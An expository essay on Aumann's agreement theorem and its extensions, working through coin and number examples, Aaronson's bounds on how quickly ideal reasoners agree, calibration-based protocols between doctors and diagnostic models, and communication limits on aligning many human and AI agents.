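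The proof is short. Ann's information divides the possible situations into groups of situations she cannot tell apart. Ben's divides them into different groups. As with the generals, whatever is common knowledge holds in every situation linked to the true one by a chain in which Ann or Ben cannot tell each situation from the next. These linked situations form a set, C.

C consists of whole groups of Ann's, because a chain that reaches one member of a group can reach the others. Call these groups G₁, G₂ and so on. If it is common knowledge that Ann's estimate for an event E is a, her estimate must be a in every one of them:

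p(E and Gᵢ) = a × p(Gᵢ).

Adding these equations gives p(E and C) = a × p(C). C also consists of whole groups of Ben's, so if his estimate is b, then p(E and C) = b × p(C). Since p(C) is not zero, a equals b.

Two people can know each other's estimates and still disagree. In a version of Aumann's own example, somebody picks a number from 1 to 4 at random, and Ann and Ben estimate the chance that it is 1 or 4. Ann learns only whether the number is above 2. Ben learns only whether it is 4.

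Suppose the number is 1. Ann's estimate is 1/2, because 1 and 2 are equally likely. Ben's is 1/3, because he can rule out only 4. Ann can work out Ben's estimate, since she knows the number isn't 4. Ben can work out hers, since it would be 1/2 whatever the number was. So each knows the other's estimate, yet the estimates differ. The estimates are not common knowledge, because Ben thinks the number may be 3, and in that case Ann would not know whether his estimate was 1/3 or 1.

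### Taking turns

If Ann and Ben announce their estimates in turn, they soon agree:

| Speaker | Estimate | What the announcement reveals | Numbers still possible to someone who only listens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 1/2 | Nothing, since she would say this for any number | 1, 2, 3, 4 |
| Ben | 1/3 | The number is not 4, or he would have said 1 | 1, 2, 3 |
| Ann | 1/2 | The number is not 3, or she would now have said 0 | 1, 2 |
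| Ben | 1/2 | Nothing new | 1, 2 |

Ann says the same thing twice, but her second announcement changes Ben's mind because she makes it after hearing his. Each works out what the other must have observed to say what they said, rather than bargaining or settling on a midpoint.

In *We Can't Disagree Forever* (1982), Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved that two people with a common prior always reach agreement in this way after a finite number of steps, if each can have only finitely many different pieces of information. For any number n, there is a case in which both people repeat the same conflicting estimates for n − 1 steps and agree at step n. Gonczarowski and Moses show that uncertain delivery times do not prevent agreement either.

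Two people can give the same estimate and still have more to learn from each other. In *Rational Dialogues*, Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis (2023) construct a conversation in which each person says 1/4 twice, and then both say 3/4. Some of the early announcements matter because they rule out situations in which the speaker would have been certain. Any finite list of estimates could come from two perfectly rational people, as long as each immediately agrees whenever the other claims certainty. An outsider with only a transcript therefore can't tell whether two such people have finished learning from each other.

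An online review of *We Can't Disagree Forever* has a simpler example. A coin is equally likely to favour heads or tails, and it lands on its favoured side 90% of the time. Somebody tosses it twice. Ann and Ben each see one randomly chosen toss, but neither knows which toss the other saw. Both see heads, so both think it 90% likely that the coin favours heads.

When Ann announces her estimate, Ben learns that she saw heads too. This is new evidence if she saw the other toss, but not if she saw the same one. The chance that both see heads is 0.855 if the coin favours heads and 0.055 if it favours tails, so Ben's estimate rises to 0.855/0.91, or about 94%. They still don't know whether they saw the same toss. If they had also told each other which toss they saw, they would have ended at 90% if it was the same one and 99% if it was not.

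### Do the coins match?

In the example of two coins under two cups, Ann saw heads on the left and Ben saw tails on the right. Suppose both coins are fair, and they want to know whether the coins match. To Ann, the other coin is equally likely to show heads or tails, so she says the probability of a match is 1/2. She would have said the same if she had seen tails, so Ben learns nothing from her answer. He says 1/2 for the same reason.

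The two reasoners agree at once, their estimates are common knowledge, and they could repeat them forever without learning anything. Yet the answer is still only distributed knowledge after the conversation, as it was before, meaning that they could work it out by pooling their information but neither knows it alone.

The economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, in a passage quoted by Econlib (2015), call someone's opinion a powerful summary of everything that person knows, powerful enough to eliminate differences of opinion that come from different information. The coin example shows that an opinion can eliminate such a difference without conveying the information behind it.

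Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that such cases are rare, in the sense that a randomly chosen prior has zero probability of producing one. Suppose each coin lands heads 51% of the time. Ann sees heads and says the chance of a match is 51%. She would have said 49% if she had seen tails, so Ben can tell that her coin landed heads. Since his landed tails, he can reply that the chance is zero.

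This depends on exact estimates, so it is less reassuring than it sounds. If Ann rounds to the nearest ten per cent, she says 50% in either case, and Ben learns as little as he did with fair coins. People rarely state their opinions to the nearest per cent, and any real message has limited precision.

### How long the conversation takes

Even if agreement is certain eventually, it might take extremely long. In his 2005 paper *The Complexity of Agreement*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found that this does not explain why honest people disagree, although he had set out to show that it does.

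Two people approximately agree if the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ. Aaronson proved that two people with a common prior who take turns announcing their estimates will approximately agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages. They need at most 64 messages to agree to within 0.25 with 75% probability, and at most 1,000 to agree to within 0.1 with 90% probability.

To see why, suppose Ann announces an estimate a, and Ben then forms an estimate b. Ben knows a and has his own information as well. Across all the situations in which Ann would announce a, his estimates average out to a. It follows that

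average of b² = average of a² + average of (b − a)².

If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is greater than δε². Every message that leaves them this far apart therefore raises the average squared estimate by more than δε². Estimates lie between 0 and 1, so this average cannot exceed 1, and there can be at most 1/(δε²) such messages.

The argument holds however much Ann and Ben know, whether each has read one book or a million. Their conversation is short because each substantial disagreement must move their estimates, which have to stay between 0 and 1.

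Suppose Ben thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Ann replies that she thinks it is 90%. If they are ideal reasoners with a common prior, the same averaging implies that Ann should expect Ben's next estimate to be 90% on average. In real arguments, most people would be delighted if the other person moved to 15%.

*Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) notes that announcing an exact estimate may take an unlimited number of bits, since the estimate can have endlessly many digits. Aaronson shows that two bits per message are enough. Each speaker says only whether their estimate is above, below or close to that of an imaginary listener who has heard the whole conversation but has no private information. The number of messages needed is still proportional to 1/(δε²).

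The method extends to groups in which people talk only to their neighbours. If there are N people and a message can get from anyone to anyone else in at most d steps, every pair can agree after a number of messages at most proportional to Nd²/(δε²).

Aaronson describes a problem in which announcing estimates takes almost 1/ε² messages, while another method takes only two short ones. The paper's best lower bound is that, for some problems, each person must send a number of bits proportional to log(1/ε). For an ε of 0.001, that is about 10 bits, compared with a million for 1/ε², so agreement could require much less communication than the guarantee allows for.

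Agreement takes little communication partly because it need not be accurate. Suppose Ann and Ben each have n bits of information, and they want to know the value of a randomly chosen function of all 2n bits. They would generally have to exchange a number of bits proportional to n to calculate it to within 0.1. But they would hardly have to talk to agree about it, because for large n both would start with estimates close to the function's average value.

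Even a short conversation can require a lot of thinking, since Ann has to work out what Ben would have said in every situation she considers possible. Aaronson gives a procedure that lets agents with limited computing power imitate ideal reasoners. The work grows exponentially with 1/(δ³ε⁶), which is a billion if ε and δ are both 0.1, though it does not grow with n. Aaronson accepts that this is impractical.

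### Forecasters with a track record

In *Tractable Agreement Protocols*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2024) replace ideal reasoning with a condition that an ordinary program can meet. They imagine a doctor and a diagnostic model that discuss one patient after another. The model was trained on data from far more patients than the doctor has seen, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter into a computer, such as how a patient reacts to touch. After each conversation, both learn the true outcome.

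A forecaster is calibrated if the event happens as often as predicted, for example on 70% of the days when the forecast is 70%. Collina and colleagues also require the event to happen on 70% of the days when the forecast is 70% and the other party had just said 40%, and likewise for every other pair of numbers. They call this slightly stronger condition conversation calibration. It involves no prior, shared or otherwise, and the patients can arrive in any order, even one that an opponent has chosen.

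If both parties meet this condition over enough days, on all but a fraction δ of the days they agree to within ε after at most 1/(ε²δ) rounds. This matches Aaronson's bound. On those days their final predictions also have a lower squared error than either party's first predictions, and longer conversations bring larger improvements.

The bound changes with what they discuss:

| What the parties exchange | Greatest number of rounds | With ε = δ = 0.1 |
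|---|---|---|
| Predictions of one quantity | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
| Predictions of d quantities | d/(ε²δ) | 1,000 × d |
| Recommended actions, such as which test to order | 1/(εδ) | 100 |

Two reasoners agree on an action when each considers the other's recommendation at most ε worse than their own. The number of rounds they need to reach this agreement does not depend on how many quantities affect the decision.

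Collina and colleagues also give an efficient way to make any predictive model approximately conversation-calibrated, whoever it talks to. For the theorem to apply, the doctor must meet this condition too, and whether real doctors do is an empirical question.

The condition also allows agreement when one side contributes nothing. A doctor who always repeats a calibrated model's prediction is conversation-calibrated too. She agrees with the model at once, without using anything she noticed about the patient.

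### When agreement does pool information

Agreement between two people is more likely to be accurate when their pieces of information are substitutes, meaning roughly that each piece is less useful to somebody who already has the other. *Agreement Implies Accuracy for Substitutable Signals* (2021) studies this case. Readings from two thermometers in the same room are an example. The two coins are the opposite, because seeing one coin helps somebody tell whether they match only if that person has also seen the other.

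In *Collaborative Prediction*, Collina, Gupta and colleagues (2025) give a version of the two-coin example and a more general condition that does not involve a prior. The condition, which they call weak learning, applies to a class of rules for predicting the outcome from both people's data together. Whenever a rule in this class does better than always guessing the average, some rule that uses only Ann's data, or only Ben's, must also do better than that guess, if only slightly.

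Each party must also make full use of their own data. On the days when Ann made a particular prediction right after a particular prediction from Ben, no rule available to her may predict better than she did, and this must hold for every such pair of predictions. Ben must meet the same standard. The doctor who echoes the model fails this standard if her own observations could have improved on the model's predictions.

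Under these conditions, the parties' predictions over a long series are about as accurate as those of the best rule in the class, although neither party has seen the other's data. The condition holds for linear rules, which multiply each piece of data by a fixed weight and add up the results. Ideal reasoners who agree are therefore at least as accurate as the best linear rule that uses all their data, whatever their common prior.

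With the two fair coins, the result depends heavily on the question. Suppose Ann and Ben want to know how many coins show heads. Ann has seen heads on hers, so she tells Ben she expects 1.5. Ben infers that her coin shows heads, adds his own tails, and correctly answers 1. A linear rule can calculate this number because it is a sum. If they ask instead whether the coins match, the best linear rule is to give a probability of 1/2 every time. Ann and Ben do as well as that rule, but always answering 1/2 doesn't help them find out whether the coins match.

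*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) shows that weak learning and a version of the substitutes condition both imply that a fixed amount of communication is enough to solve the problem. These guarantees therefore cover only problems that require little communication. The paper also shows that the benefit of reaching agreement can fall exponentially as a problem requires more communication.

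### Many agents with many objectives

In *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human–AI Alignment*, Nayebi (2025) applies this theory to the problem of getting AI systems to share human aims. There are N agents, some human and some artificial, and M objectives. Each objective assigns a score between 0 and 1 to each of D possible states. For every objective, all the agents must, with high probability, agree to within ε on the expected score. They need not have a common prior, and ν measures how far apart their priors are.

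Nayebi gives three lower bounds on the communication needed in the worst case:

| Methods covered | Bits needed, up to a constant factor |
|---|---|
| All methods | MN² log(1/ε) |
| Methods that leave the agents' beliefs no further apart than their priors | MN² (ν + log(1/ε)) |
| Methods that first build a common prior in a particular way, where each bit has a limited effect on beliefs | MN² (Dν + log(1/ε)) |

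The third bound also assumes a special structure in what the agents know at the start.

Nayebi concludes that trying to encode all human values inevitably leads to misalignment. The first bound only weakly supports this. Ignoring the constant factor, 10 agents with 1,000 objectives and an ε of 0.01 give a bound of about 660,000 bits, less data than a typical photograph. The bound becomes a serious obstacle only if the number of objectives or agents is enormous.

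The factor of N² is also doubtful. In the proof, each objective is the sum of the agents' private numbers, and Nayebi adds up the bits that every pair of agents would need. But one message can serve many pairs. Each agent could send its number to a coordinator, who would send everyone the total. This takes about 2N messages, whose length grows only slowly with N. The dependence on M is better supported, because if the objectives concern unrelated facts, discussing one does not help with the others.

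The third bound is more worrying, though it covers fewer methods. Fifty yes-or-no facts give about 10¹⁵ possible states. With two agents, two objectives and a ν of 0.1, the bound is about 10¹⁵ bits, or more than 100 terabytes. Aaronson's limit does not depend on the number of states because it assumes a common prior. Agents who have to build a common prior may lose this advantage.

Nayebi also proves that the agents can always reach agreement, after a number of messages at most proportional to MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²). The first term again grows with the number of states. In the worst case, the agents have to keep talking until each has narrowed the possibilities to about two on average, because until then there may be no common prior that fits all their beliefs. By that point they have nearly pooled their information. These results are a good reason to settle on a short list of priorities, as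 Nayebi recommends, but they do not show that a longer list must fail.

### Different priors and shared mistakes

Critics of Aumann's theorem have mostly attacked its assumption of a common prior. Suppose neither Ann nor Ben has any private information about a new drug, but she starts out 90% sure that it works and he starts out 10% sure. They can announce these figures forever without learning anything. Outside evidence can bring them closer. If a trial gives results that are 1,000 times as likely if the drug works, Ann's estimate rises to 99.99% and Ben's to 99.1%.

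The economist John Harsanyi argued that people who had always received the same information would have no rational basis for assigning different probabilities. Aumann acknowledges that people who respect each other's opinions do disagree, and suggests that each may suspect the other of systematic errors in reasoning. Aaronson asks what could have made two people's priors differ. If a teacher did, we can treat the teaching as evidence and consider the priors they held before it. Repeating this may lead back to their genes, and it is hard to see why anyone should trust an opinion they would not hold if they had different genes. The argument is a good reason to be modest about one's own prior, but it does not show which prior Ann and Ben should adopt instead.

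Noise in the messages is a smaller problem. When Aaronson has the agents add random errors of a known kind to their estimates, the limit on the number of messages only doubles. Dishonesty is more serious, since Aumann's argument requires people to trust each other's reports. If someone selling a house always says that the roof probably doesn't leak, the buyer learns nothing from hearing it.

Honest people with a common prior can also agree on something false. Suppose the biased coin favours tails, but Ann and Ben both see heads. They will agree that it is 94% likely to favour heads, and neither has made a mistake. If their prior is correct, this happens in only about 6% of the cases in which both see heads. If the prior is wrong, the 6% limit no longer applies. As Aaronson points out, the true situation may then be one that both consider vanishingly unlikely, and they could agree quickly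 and confidently on the wrong answer.

### A hundred coins

Suppose a hundred people each see a different fair coin and want to know whether the number of heads is even. Each puts the probability at one half, so they agree immediately. Even if 99 of them told one another exactly what they had seen, they would still say one half, because the answer still depends on the last coin. If all hundred report their coins, those hundred bits are enough to answer this question and any other about how the coins landed.

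A group that wants to know everything its members have seen therefore has to exchange observations as well as conclusions. This is easy with coins, but it may be impractical when the observations are vast or, like a doctor's impression of a patient, hard to put into words. The group can still answer some questions well without every observation. If one report is missing, it knows the total number of heads to within one, but it has no idea whether that total is even. One false report would make it certain of the wrong answer about whether the total is even.

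Many partly informed agents can thus agree on what to do long before they know what a single agent with all their data would know. Whether their decision is as good as that agent's depends on the problem, and they cannot tell from their agreement alone.
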